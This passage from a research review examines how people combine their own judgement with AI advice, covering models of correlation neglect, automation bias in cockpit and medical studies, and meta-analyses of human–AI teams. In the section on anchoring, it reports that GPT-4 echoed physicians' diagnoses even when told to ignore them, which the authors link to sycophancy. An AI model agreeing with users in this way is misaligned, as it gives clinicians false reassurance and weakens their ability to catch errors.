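The loss is the average squared error, which is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) for the human alone and 1/(τ₀ + τ_A) for the AI alone. A person who neglects the overlap treats the prior estimate, their own estimate and the AI's as independent, and weights each in proportion to its precision. The weights are τ₀/T, τ_H/T and τ_A/T, where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

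To find the resulting loss, we square each weight and multiply it by the variance of that source's error. This gives τ₀/T², τ_H/T² and τ_A/T², which add up to 1/T. But the human's and the AI's errors also have a covariance of λ/τ_H, because some of their cues are the same. This adds twice the product of their weights and the covariance, which is 2λτ_A/T². The total is:

loss = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The first term is the loss if the three sources were independent. The second is the extra loss from their overlap, which has two causes. The AI provides less new information than its precision suggests, which no weighting could change. The person also counts the shared cues twice, which better weighting would avoid.

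The best weighting uses only the part of the AI's answer that the human could not have predicted from their own evidence. The precision of that part is:

τ_new = (1 − λ)² / (1/τ_A − λ²/τ_H)

The best possible loss is then 1/(τ₀ + τ_H + τ_new). The table compares three AIs that advise the same person, with τ₀ = 1 and τ_H = 4, so the human alone always has a loss of 0.200.

| | Weak AI | Equal AI | Strong AI |
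|---|---|---|---|
| AI's precision | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Overlap λ | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Loss of the AI alone | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.059 |
| Loss of a human who neglects overlap | 0.217 | 0.160 | 0.062 |
| Loss with the best weights | 0.199 | 0.158 | 0.058 |
| Weight the neglectful human gives the AI | 17% | 44% | 76% |
| Best weight for the AI | 3% | 42% | 89% |

The person does worse with the weak AI than without it, which *A Bayesian Framework* calls impairment. The AI mostly repeats what the person already knows, but the person treats the repetition as confirmation. The AI's answer should get a weight of only 3%.

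With the equally accurate AI, the pair has a lower loss than either partner alone, so it achieves complementarity. Neglecting the overlap hardly matters here, because the person's and the AI's estimates should get equal weights anyway. The person's only mistake is giving the prior estimate slightly too little weight.

With the strong AI, the person's loss falls from 0.200 to 0.062, but simply adopting the AI's answer would lower it to 0.059, so automation is better here. The AI already has 80% of the person's evidence, and this shared evidence makes up only a fifth of the AI's total. The person treats all of their own evidence as independent of the AI's and so gives the AI's answer too little weight. Correlation neglect can therefore lead people to give a weak AI too much weight and a strong one too little.

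Even with the best weights, a person who combines their own judgement with the strong AI's answer reduces the loss only slightly, from the AI's 0.059 to 0.058. The loss would be 0.056 if the person could see the AI's new cues separately instead of a single estimate that mixes them with familiar ones. An AI that explains which evidence it used may therefore be more useful than one that gives only its conclusion, provided the person can tell which evidence is new.

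Impairment requires an overlap above one half, and it ends once the AI's precision exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1). For the person in the table, an AI with an overlap of 0.7 is harmful up to a precision of 2. The pair then outperforms both partners until the AI's precision reaches about 4.8, after which the AI does better alone. At an overlap of 0.9, the AI is harmful up to a precision of 4. At that point it is as good as the human, and a more precise AI does better alone than the pair, so the pair never outperforms both partners.

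### Can too little trust be useful?

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), by the same six researchers, extends the model to yes/no questions. It describes a person by two numbers. The first is how much of the overlap the person takes into account, from none to all of it. The second is trust, which multiplies the weight the person would otherwise give to the AI. A trust of 1 leaves that weight unchanged, and a trust of 0.5 halves it.

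Lower trust partly protects a person who ignores overlap completely. They still count shared evidence twice, but give the second count less weight. At a trust of 1, an AI can impair their decisions if the overlap exceeds 50%, while at a trust of 0.5 the overlap must exceed 75%.

The protection has a drawback when the AI is strong. At an overlap of 50%, the AI alone overtakes the pair when its evidence is 1.62 times as strong as the human's with trust at 1, but at only 1.41 times with trust at 0.5. A general warning to be sceptical of AI would therefore help some people and harm others, depending on which AI they use and what they know. It would be safer to teach people to ask which evidence behind the AI's answer they have not already considered.

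### A guarantee when the AI's accuracy is unknown

In these models, the person knows how precise the AI is. Byun and Wilder's guarantee, described earlier, applies when the person does not know this, as with a scientist who can run only a few experiments. It holds if the errors that the person and the AI may share are small enough.

In symbols, let γ be the largest possible covariance between their errors, δ the smallest possible covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth, and n the share of the variance in the human's estimates that is noise. Adding some positive multiple of the AI's estimate to the human's is then certain to reduce the squared error if and only if:

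γ < δ × n

The reason is easiest to see from what happens when the human adds b times the AI's estimate to their own. The average squared error changes by:

b² × (variance of the AI's estimates) − 2b × (covariance of the AI's estimates with what the human missed)

What the human missed is the truth minus the human's estimate. The first term is the noise the AI's estimate adds, and the second is the benefit of correcting the human's mistakes. When b is small, b² is much smaller, so adding a little of the AI's estimate helps whenever it tends to be high where the human is too low. Byun and Wilder's condition ensures that this holds even in the worst case.

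Byun and Wilder scale the human's estimates so that each is the best guess from the human's own evidence. With that scaling, the condition simplifies algebraically to requiring that the AI's estimates have a higher covariance with the truth than with the human's estimates. The scientist can measure the covariance between the AI's and the human's estimates without running any experiments, but the AI's covariance with the truth must come from some justified belief about the AI. If that belief is too weak, close agreement between the AI and the human could be entirely due to shared mistakes.

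Suppose the quantities the scientist wants to predict have a variance of 1, and the scientist's own estimates have an error variance of 0.50. The AI's estimates have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.3 with the scientist's. If the scientist is sure that the AI's estimates have a covariance of at least 0.4 with the truth, adding a tenth of the AI's estimate (measured from the average) to their own reduces the error variance to 0.49 or less. If that covariance could be as low as 0.3, no weight on the AI's estimate is guaranteed to reduce the error variance.

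The guaranteed gain is larger when the errors are negatively correlated. If the covariance between the two sets of estimates in the example were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the errors would be negatively correlated in the worst case, and the guaranteed error variance would fall to 0.41. But in the forecasting data described earlier, the correlations were nearly always positive.

The theorem guarantees augmentation, which compares the pair only with the human alone, so the pair may still do far worse than the AI alone. If the AI's covariance with the truth turned out to be 0.9 in the first version of the example, the cautious rule would reduce the error variance from 0.50 to 0.39, but the AI alone would have achieved 0.20.

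Byun and Wilder also consider a yes/no decision about running an experiment. It costs c and pays 1 if the effect exceeds some threshold, so it is worth running if the chance of success is at least c. An encouraging prediction from the AI can raise the expected effect but lower this chance, because it also reduces the uncertainty. If the threshold is 1 and the scientist expects an effect of 0, with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of success is 16%. An AI prediction that raises the expected effect to 0.1 and narrows the standard deviation to 0.8 lowers the chance to 13%.

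Their rule for this decision therefore calculates the lowest and highest chances of success compatible with what the scientist believes about the AI. The scientist runs the experiment if the lowest is at least c, doesn't run it if the highest is no more than c, and otherwise keeps their original decision. When shared errors are small enough to meet the same condition as before, this rule never does worse on average than the scientist alone.

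### What a record of past cases adds

The theorem in Peng, Garg and Kleinberg's *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* implies that following the more confident party can fail even if both give calibrated probabilities. In an example adapted from the paper's proof, a physician and an AI estimate the probability that each of 24 patients has a disease.

| Number of patients | Physician's probability | AI's probability | Actual condition |
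|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 30% | Sick |
| 2 | 60% | 0% | Healthy |
| 7 | 0% | 30% | Healthy |
| 3 | 30% | 60% | Sick |
| 2 | 0% | 60% | Healthy |
| 7 | 30% | 0% | Healthy |

The physician and the AI are both perfectly calibrated. Of the five patients the physician gives a 60% chance of disease, three are sick. Of the ten given a 30% chance, three are sick, and all nine given a 0% chance are healthy. The same is true of the AI.

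If the person and the AI each call a patient sick when their estimated probability of disease is above 50%, each makes five mistakes. Following whichever is more confident leads to six mistakes, because all six sick patients would go home. For each of these patients, one of the two gives a 30% chance of disease, and therefore a 70% chance of health, which is more confident than the other's 60% chance of disease. Averaging the two probabilities gives 45% for these patients and produces the same six mistakes.

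A record of past cases would show that patients with one probability of 60% and one of 30% are always sick, which neither party's calibration shows. A rule based on that record would make no mistakes.

The theorem has an exception for complete certainty, because no further evidence can make a calibrated 0% or 100% wrong. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one party decide and the other step in only to correct obvious errors. A probability of 95% is not enough for the guarantee, because it may be misleading in exactly the cases where the other party disagrees.

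The theorem applies to the accuracy of yes/no decisions made without knowing how the two sources are related. If the goal is instead to give probabilities with a small squared error, the average of the two sources is never worse than the worse source. If the sources are known to be independent, a rule can use their independence in place of a record.

Collecting a useful record can take a long time. If the person and the AI each give probabilities to the nearest 10%, there are 121 possible combinations, and many of them will rarely occur. A statistical model such as the one by Steyvers and colleagues needs fewer cases, because it assumes a pattern that connects the combinations.

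### How well the assumptions hold

The model in *A Bayesian Framework* assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, but the formula for the neglectful person's loss needs only variances and covariances, so it also holds for other distributions if the person uses the same weights. The best weights depend more on the shape of the distribution. If an AI is nearly right on most questions and wildly wrong on a few, no fixed weight is ideal, and a person should give its answer less weight when it is far from what their own evidence makes plausible.

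Byun and Wilder also prove their guarantee for errors that are not normally distributed, but only in the easier case, where the human's and the AI's errors do not tend to go in the same direction. The proof requires that the AI's estimates rise at some minimum rate as the true value rises, and that its expected error not rise with the human's.

The assumption of a fixed overlap has mixed support. According to *A Bayesian Framework*, a better AI draws more cues from the same pool, so the share of its cues that a given person already has should stay about the same. That share would change if the AI gained new kinds of data or people started to look at different evidence. It also cannot exceed τ_H/τ_A, because the AI cannot share more evidence than the human has. If the AI's precision is sixteen times the human's, the overlap is at most about 6%, even if the AI has everything the human knows.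 A low overlap therefore does not prove that the human still has much to contribute.

Kong and colleagues estimated the overlap from 2,199 pairs of answers in ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's response. The overlap was about 20% in mathematics, 4% in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning, which fits the idea that it depends on the subject. But it also differed between models, at 13% for the small Llama-3.1-8b and 7% for the stronger GPT-4o.

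The models also assume that people never learn. *A Bayesian Framework* concludes that a sufficiently capable AI will eventually do better alone, but this assumes that people keep neglecting the overlap as the AI improves. The ChatBench data are inconsistent with complete neglect, but they do not show how much of the overlap the workers recognised, because there was too little overlap for this to have a large effect.

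Too little trust in the AI seems to have been a larger problem than too much. Kong and colleagues estimate that workers gave the AI's information 28.5% of the weight it deserved. That figure probably overstates the workers' mistake, because it measures the strength of the AI's evidence by how often the model answered the same question correctly in up to 50 attempts. The workers never saw those results, so they could not have adjusted their trust to match them.

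More direct evidence suggests that workers underused GPT-4o. Those who saw its responses were right 85.1% of the time, while the model alone was right 88.4%, so they would have done better by always following it. They switched to its answer in about 70% of disagreements. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the two answers based on the worker's confidence and the model's record on the question. It followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements and was right 87.7% of the time overall.

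For Llama, the same kind of rule was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the workers. The rule used only two numbers, while the workers could read the model's response and judge its reasoning. With a model that was right only 78.7% of the time, reading the response apparently helped more than having a better general estimate of how far to trust the model.

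## How does seeing the AI's answer change what people get wrong?

Seeing an AI's answer can correct a person's mistake or introduce a new one. People who follow the AI too readily adopt its errors, so they end up wrong on the same cases as the AI even if their errors had little in common before. If they mostly ignore it, their errors stay different from the AI's, but they lose much of the benefit of its correct answers.

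Suppose a person and an AI are each right on 80 of 100 yes/no questions and their errors are independent. They disagree on 32 questions, and each is right on 16 of those. The person then sees the AI's answers and switches to them in half of the disagreements, without knowing who is right. This corrects eight of the person's mistakes and introduces eight new ones, so the person is still right on 80 questions. But both are now wrong on 12 questions instead of 4, which raises the correlation between their errors from 0 to 0.5, and only 16 disagreements remain as signs that one of them is wrong.

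The correlation in this example equals the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. Someone who switches in half of them relies on the AI both too much and too little, because they adopt half of the AI's errors that they would have avoided alone and reject half of its useful corrections. To become more accurate, they would have to switch more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong.

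### Missed events in a simulated cockpit

Psychologists studied over-reliance on flight automation long before language models existed. Skitka's *Automation*, a 1990s report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates flew simulated flights. They kept a marker on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right.

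Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed, on average, 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

On average, these students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure for both was 94%. Although they trusted it less than its accuracy warranted, they still relied on it when they should have checked. This may be because the moving target took up most of their attention, so it was convenient to let the aid watch everything else. Asking people how much they trust an AI may therefore reveal little about how they will use it.

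The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. They got about 11 more right among the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and about 6 fewer among the 12 that it did not. At those rates, an aid that failed on 20% of events would have brought no benefit, unless the students had noticed the extra failures and become more careful.

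### Planted errors in medical advice

The students could have checked the aid by looking at a gauge, but a physician who doubts an AI's diagnosis usually has no instrument that gives the right answer and has to weigh its reasoning against their own.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether training protects physicians from bad AI advice. In the summer of 2025, they gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

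Physicians whose advice contained no planted errors scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed advice in half of their cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. Since the flawed advice affected only half of the cases, the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average loss.

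Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that this is the ordinary effect of wrong information, not automation bias. Physicians who found the same mistake in a colleague's note might follow it just as often. The trial cannot rule this out. Its public registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), lists only two groups, and both received advice from ChatGPT-4o.

A third group could settle the matter if its members got the same flawed text but believed an experienced colleague had written it. If they lost as many points, the objection would be right, and if they lost fewer, the difference would measure how much more readily physicians accept a mistake from a machine. A group with no advice would show whether flawed advice leaves physicians worse off than no advice.

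The objection does not apply to the events that Skitka's students missed when the aid failed to announce them, because the aid had given no wrong information about those events and students working without the aid noticed nearly all of them.

When physicians copy an AI's mistake, human and AI errors overlap more, whether or not the physicians would have copied the same mistake from a person. But if they are just as likely to copy a mistake from a person, warning them about AI in particular will help less than teaching them to check any advice against the evidence.

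An experiment with radiologists suggests how strong the overlap can become. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicious findings. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct so that the product would seem credible, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

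| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Applied to the 40 mammograms, these rates give a correlation of about 0.56 between the errors of the least experienced radiologists and the errors in the suggestions, and about 0.37 for the most experienced. Without the suggestions, there would have been little reason for the radiologists' errors to fall on the 12 mammograms where the suggestions were wrong. The most experienced radiologists copied fewer of the wrong suggestions, but they still copied some. These correlations may be higher than in everyday practice, because few products with 30% of their suggestions wrong would reach a clinic, and because the correct suggestions at the start encouraged the radiologists to trust the later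 ones.

### Anchoring in both directions

A common suggestion is to have people write down their own answer before they see the AI's. Otherwise they may anchor on the AI's answer, meaning that they start from it and adjust too little. But when a physician answers first, the AI can anchor on the physician's answer.

Everett and colleagues compared the two orders in the trial described earlier. Physicians averaged 85% when GPT-4 answered first, 82% when it answered second and 75% without AI. The paper gives GPT-4's own score as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. The higher figure appears to be the median (89.5%), and the lower one is the mean, which is the right comparison because the physicians' scores are also means.

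The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance. But on the decisions that matter most for a patient, the final diagnosis and the next steps, physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Among those who answered first, scores on these decisions rose in 36% of cases after they saw the model's answer and fell in 8%. Anchoring on an AI does little harm on average if the AI is usually right, as GPT-4 was on these cases.

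The model also anchored on the physicians. Its diagnoses matched theirs far more often when it had seen them first, as mentioned earlier, and so did the next steps it suggested. The figures come from a random sample of 29 cases from each group:

| | Model went first | Model had seen the physician's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All the physician's diagnoses on the model's list | 3% | 48% |
| All the physician's next steps on the model's list | 24% | 52% |

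The physician's answers sometimes influenced the model even when it was explicitly told to disregard them. The sample is small, and the researchers chose this comparison after the trial. Still, the physicians in the first column read the model's list before writing their own, which should have raised the overlap there if it had any effect. The higher overlap in the second column is therefore hard to explain unless the model used the physicians' answers.

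Everett and colleagues link this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement favourably.

A model's agreement with a physician is less informative if the model sometimes copies the physician's diagnosis. Suppose a physician's leading diagnosis is right 60% of the time, and an independent model lists that diagnosis in 90% of cases where it is right and 20% of cases where it is wrong. The model's agreement then raises the chance that the diagnosis is right from 60% to 87%. Now suppose the model repeats the physician's diagnosis half of the time and works independently the other half. It will list the diagnosis in 95% of cases where it is right and 60% where it is wrong, so its agreement raises the chance only to 70%. The physician sees the same agreement in both cases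 and may be equally reassured by it.

In the trial, 96% of the physicians who saw the model's recommendations before answering, and 97% of those who answered first, said the recommendations increased their confidence in their own diagnoses. For the second group, some of that reassurance came from recommendations generated after the model had received their answers. Software could avoid this by giving the model only the case, storing its answer and then giving it the physician's list.

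Answering before seeing the AI's answer does not reliably protect people from wrong advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on a study in which researchers secretly moved 30% of an AI's ratings of medical images by one category, making them wrong but still plausible. When radiologists saw the AI's rating first, they followed the altered rating in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they rated the image first, they changed a correct rating to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%). The second figure is clearer evidence of the AI's influence, because some radiologists who saw its rating first might have made the same mistake without it.

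### When people use too little of the AI's information

In other studies, the main problem is that people stick to their own judgement. According to BioWorld, researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden analysed a trial of AI in breast screening and found that radiologists trusted themselves and their colleagues far more than the AI, even when the AI was much more accurate.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much of an AI's information radiologists use. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of several conditions from chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, sometimes the probabilities from the image classifier CheXpert, and sometimes both. The classifier used only the X-ray. Five specialists with at least ten years' experience assessed the same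 patients, and the researchers counted a condition as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%.

The classifier ranked patients more accurately than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a condition and one without, it gives the higher probability to the patient who has it 85% of the time. Combining its predictions with the radiologists' in the best way would raise this to 88%. Showing the radiologists the predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the classifier's but did not make them more accurate on average. Showing them the clinical history reduced the average gap between their estimates and the specialists' verdicts by 4%.

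Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. Radiologists became more accurate when the classifier was confident that a condition was absent, and less accurate when it gave a mid-range probability. They also improved when they had been unsure themselves, but did worse when they had been confident that the condition was absent.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists revise their estimates. It uses log odds, the logarithm of the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. In this form, independent pieces of evidence can simply be added. The version that best matched the data was:

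log odds after seeing the AI = 0.26 × evidence from the AI + 0.88 × log odds before seeing it

Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would set both weights to 1 and count as "evidence from the AI" only what was new to them. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Kong and colleagues estimated a similar underweighting among online workers, though they used different questions and a different method.

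The radiologists became less accurate because they did not account for the evidence they shared with the AI. That mistake can move a person's estimate in the wrong direction. Giving the AI's answer too little weight could not have caused the harm alone, because someone who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the best estimate.

For example, suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist gives one patient a 10% chance of having it while the AI gives 30%. Taken alone, the AI's figure is evidence for the condition because it is above the base rate. With the weights above, the radiologist's estimate rises to about 17%. But the AI may have reacted to a faint shadow that the radiologist has already examined and discounted. If only 8% of patients with this pair of readings have the condition, the radiologist should have lowered the estimate from 10%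 to 8%.

Agarwal and colleagues checked this by dividing the cases according to what the fitted model predicts. On average, a radiologist's estimate differed from the specialists' verdict by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. In cases where radiologists who neglect the shared evidence should still move their estimates in the right direction, and not too far, seeing the AI's answer reduced this gap by 0.095. In cases where they should move their estimates in the wrong direction, seeing it increased the gap by 0.042.

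The researchers did not register this part of the analysis in advance, and CheXpert is an older system built for one task. But *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which studies how people revise their beliefs after an AI's recommendation, also finds this underweighting, or automation neglect, both in its own experiment and in the radiologists' data.

People may give an AI's answer too little weight because they overrate their own judgement. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people responded too little to an AI's predictions, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own evidence and, to a lesser extent, because they underestimated the AI. If that holds more widely, showing people their own error rates would help more than telling them how accurate the AI is.

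These findings are consistent with the experiments on planted errors, which measured what people do when the AI is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weight people give the AI over all cases. A radiologist can give an AI too little weight on average and still follow some of its mistakes, like the person in the first example who switched in half of the disagreements.

In a working hospital, it is harder to tell which problem is occurring. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) studied radiologists using an AI to look for pulmonary embolisms, which are blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists disagreed with the AI much less often after an initial period, and then the rate levelled off. They may have learned when the AI was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it. An independent review of the scans could show which happened, because radiologists who had learned would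 agree more often with the AI's correct findings but not with its mistakes.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

An explanation could help people rely on an AI more selectively, because a bad argument may expose a wrong answer. But language models can write convincing arguments for wrong answers.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats for GPT-4's advice with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

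| Format of the advice | Accuracy of GPT-4's first choice | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain from the step-by-step argument was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians judge whether the advice is right. The last column only partly supports this. Radiologists who saw a step-by-step argument followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the list, but about as often as those who saw little or no explanation.

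Some of the benefit arose because GPT-4's advice was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. On the cases where its diagnosis and explanation were equally good or bad in all three formats, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with the step-by-step argument, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis. After statistical adjustment for the quality of the advice, radiologists were still more accurate with the argument than with either other format. However, GPT-4's first choice was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, so the figures for wrong advice come from very few patients.

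The list result is surprising because physicians use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so physicians stop thinking about what it might have left out. The raters in Shi and colleagues' study also gained little from seeing several suggestions.

Whether people can use an explanation also seems to depend on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first had 27 people solve visual puzzles by finding the missing piece of a pattern. The participants answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, even though their accuracy did not improve at that step.

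The results were different for verbal reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Cohen and colleagues chose questions so that ChatGPT-5 was right on 60% of them. People who saw only its answers were right 48.5% of the time, while those who also saw its explanations were right 72.5% of the time. The group that saw explanations accepted more of its right answers (89.2%, compared with 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5%, compared with 27.5%).

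Explanations worked better on the LSAT questions, perhaps because a reader can compare each step of a verbal argument with the text of the question. A written account of a visual pattern is harder to check, especially if the model has misread the image. Even on the LSAT questions, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

Medical studies also disagree about whether explanations help. AuntMinnieEurope reports that in the experiment with altered image ratings, explanations significantly reduced how often radiologists followed wrong ratings, whether the AI's rating came first or second. In an earlier study, clinicians received predictions from a deliberately biased AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, they were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

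### How people read the AI's confidence

Showing people the AI's confidence is another way to tell them when to check its answer. In a second study of visual puzzles, with 100 participants, Cohen and colleagues showed one group the probability the AI gave to each possible answer. That group corrected 37.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 16.2% for a group that saw written explanations. The difference was not quite statistically significant, and the probabilities and explanations came from different AI systems. On the LSAT questions, people who saw probabilities were right 47.0% of the time, slightly less often than those who saw only the AI's answers.

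People also compare the AI's confidence with their own. In the first puzzle study, each extra point of a participant's own confidence on a five-point scale reduced their odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. This is sensible for people who know when they are right, but it makes people who are confidently wrong less likely to correct their errors.

People can also put in less effort when an AI is confident, as Agarwal and Moehring found with their fact-checkers. This saves time when the AI's prediction is right, but it also means that people check its confident mistakes the least and are most likely to repeat them.

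A warning can come from a source other than the AI that gave the advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in their second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic light for the advice on each case. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

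The physicians saw the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so the trial does not show which of them helped. The ratings are the more likely cause, since a general accuracy figure cannot identify the three flawed cases. The ratings also gave the physicians new information, in effect the assessments of three more models, so the physicians may have improved without reasoning more carefully.

The benefit would probably be smaller in ordinary use, where errors are rarer. If the whole gain came from the flawed cases, it averaged about 15 points on those cases. With errors in 10% of cases instead of half, the average gain across all cases would be about 1.5 points.

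Planted errors are also easier for other models to detect than many real ones. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice, so the three rating models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that when language models make their own errors, they often choose the same wrong answer. In those cases, the rating models could give the wrong advice a green light, and a physician who trusted the light would have even less reason to check.

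## Do human–AI pairs beat the better partner alone?

Some human–AI pairs have beaten both partners working alone, while others have done worse than the AI alone. To find out which is more common, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Their search found 5,126 papers, and they kept the 74 that reported results for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers describe 106 experiments and yield 370 effect sizes, because many experiments tested several kinds of help or scored the results in several ways.

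Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, an effect size that puts results measured in different units on one scale. It is the pair's average score minus the comparison score, divided by the standard deviation of participants' scores, with a correction for small samples. If participants' accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a pair that is 2.3 points less accurate than its better partner has a g of −0.23. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the same g means a gap of 4.6 points.

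Compared with the human alone, the pairs had an average g of +0.64. Compared with the better partner, they had an average g of −0.23, so the typical pair achieved augmentation but not complementarity. The results against the better partner varied widely:

| Effect sizes included | Average g against the better partner | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Human better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
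| AI better than human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, while in a creation task they produce open-ended work, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can do at least as well as a person.

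The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the results depend heavily on how well people judged when to follow the AI. In an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, people used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. On photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and pairs 90%. On telling fake hotel reviews from real ones, people alone were right 55% of the time and pairs 69%, below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Another possible reason is that people who can barely spot a fake review have little to add.

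### Newer AI, similar losses

Most of the AI systems in these experiments were not generative, and newer ones have since overtaken them. There was some reason to expect better results from later studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

A larger analysis of generative AI still found a loss. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the figures. By October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. On average, pairs did better than humans alone (g = +0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). This loss is larger than the earlier −0.23, but the difference could be due to chance.

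Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, include a score for the AI alone. The other experiments can show that AI helped people, but not that the people added anything to the AI. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it tends to lag behind the newest models.

A second AI, from a different family, checked samples of the agents' work. It agreed with 90% of their decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of their decisions about which papers to include. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models from different families may make similar errors, and their own checks were small.

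### Would people do better with practice?

Part of the loss may come from how researchers design these experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues make this argument in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026, first posted in December 2025), a reanalysis of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. They recorded whether participants had practice trials, how many cases they judged and whether they were told the right answer after each one. In a typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice or feedback, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong.

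Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback. Pairs in those conditions had an average g of +0.12 against the better partner, compared with −0.17 for pairs without feedback. The evidence for a difference is weak, with a Bayes factor of 2.4, meaning the data are 2.4 times as probable if feedback matters as if it does not.

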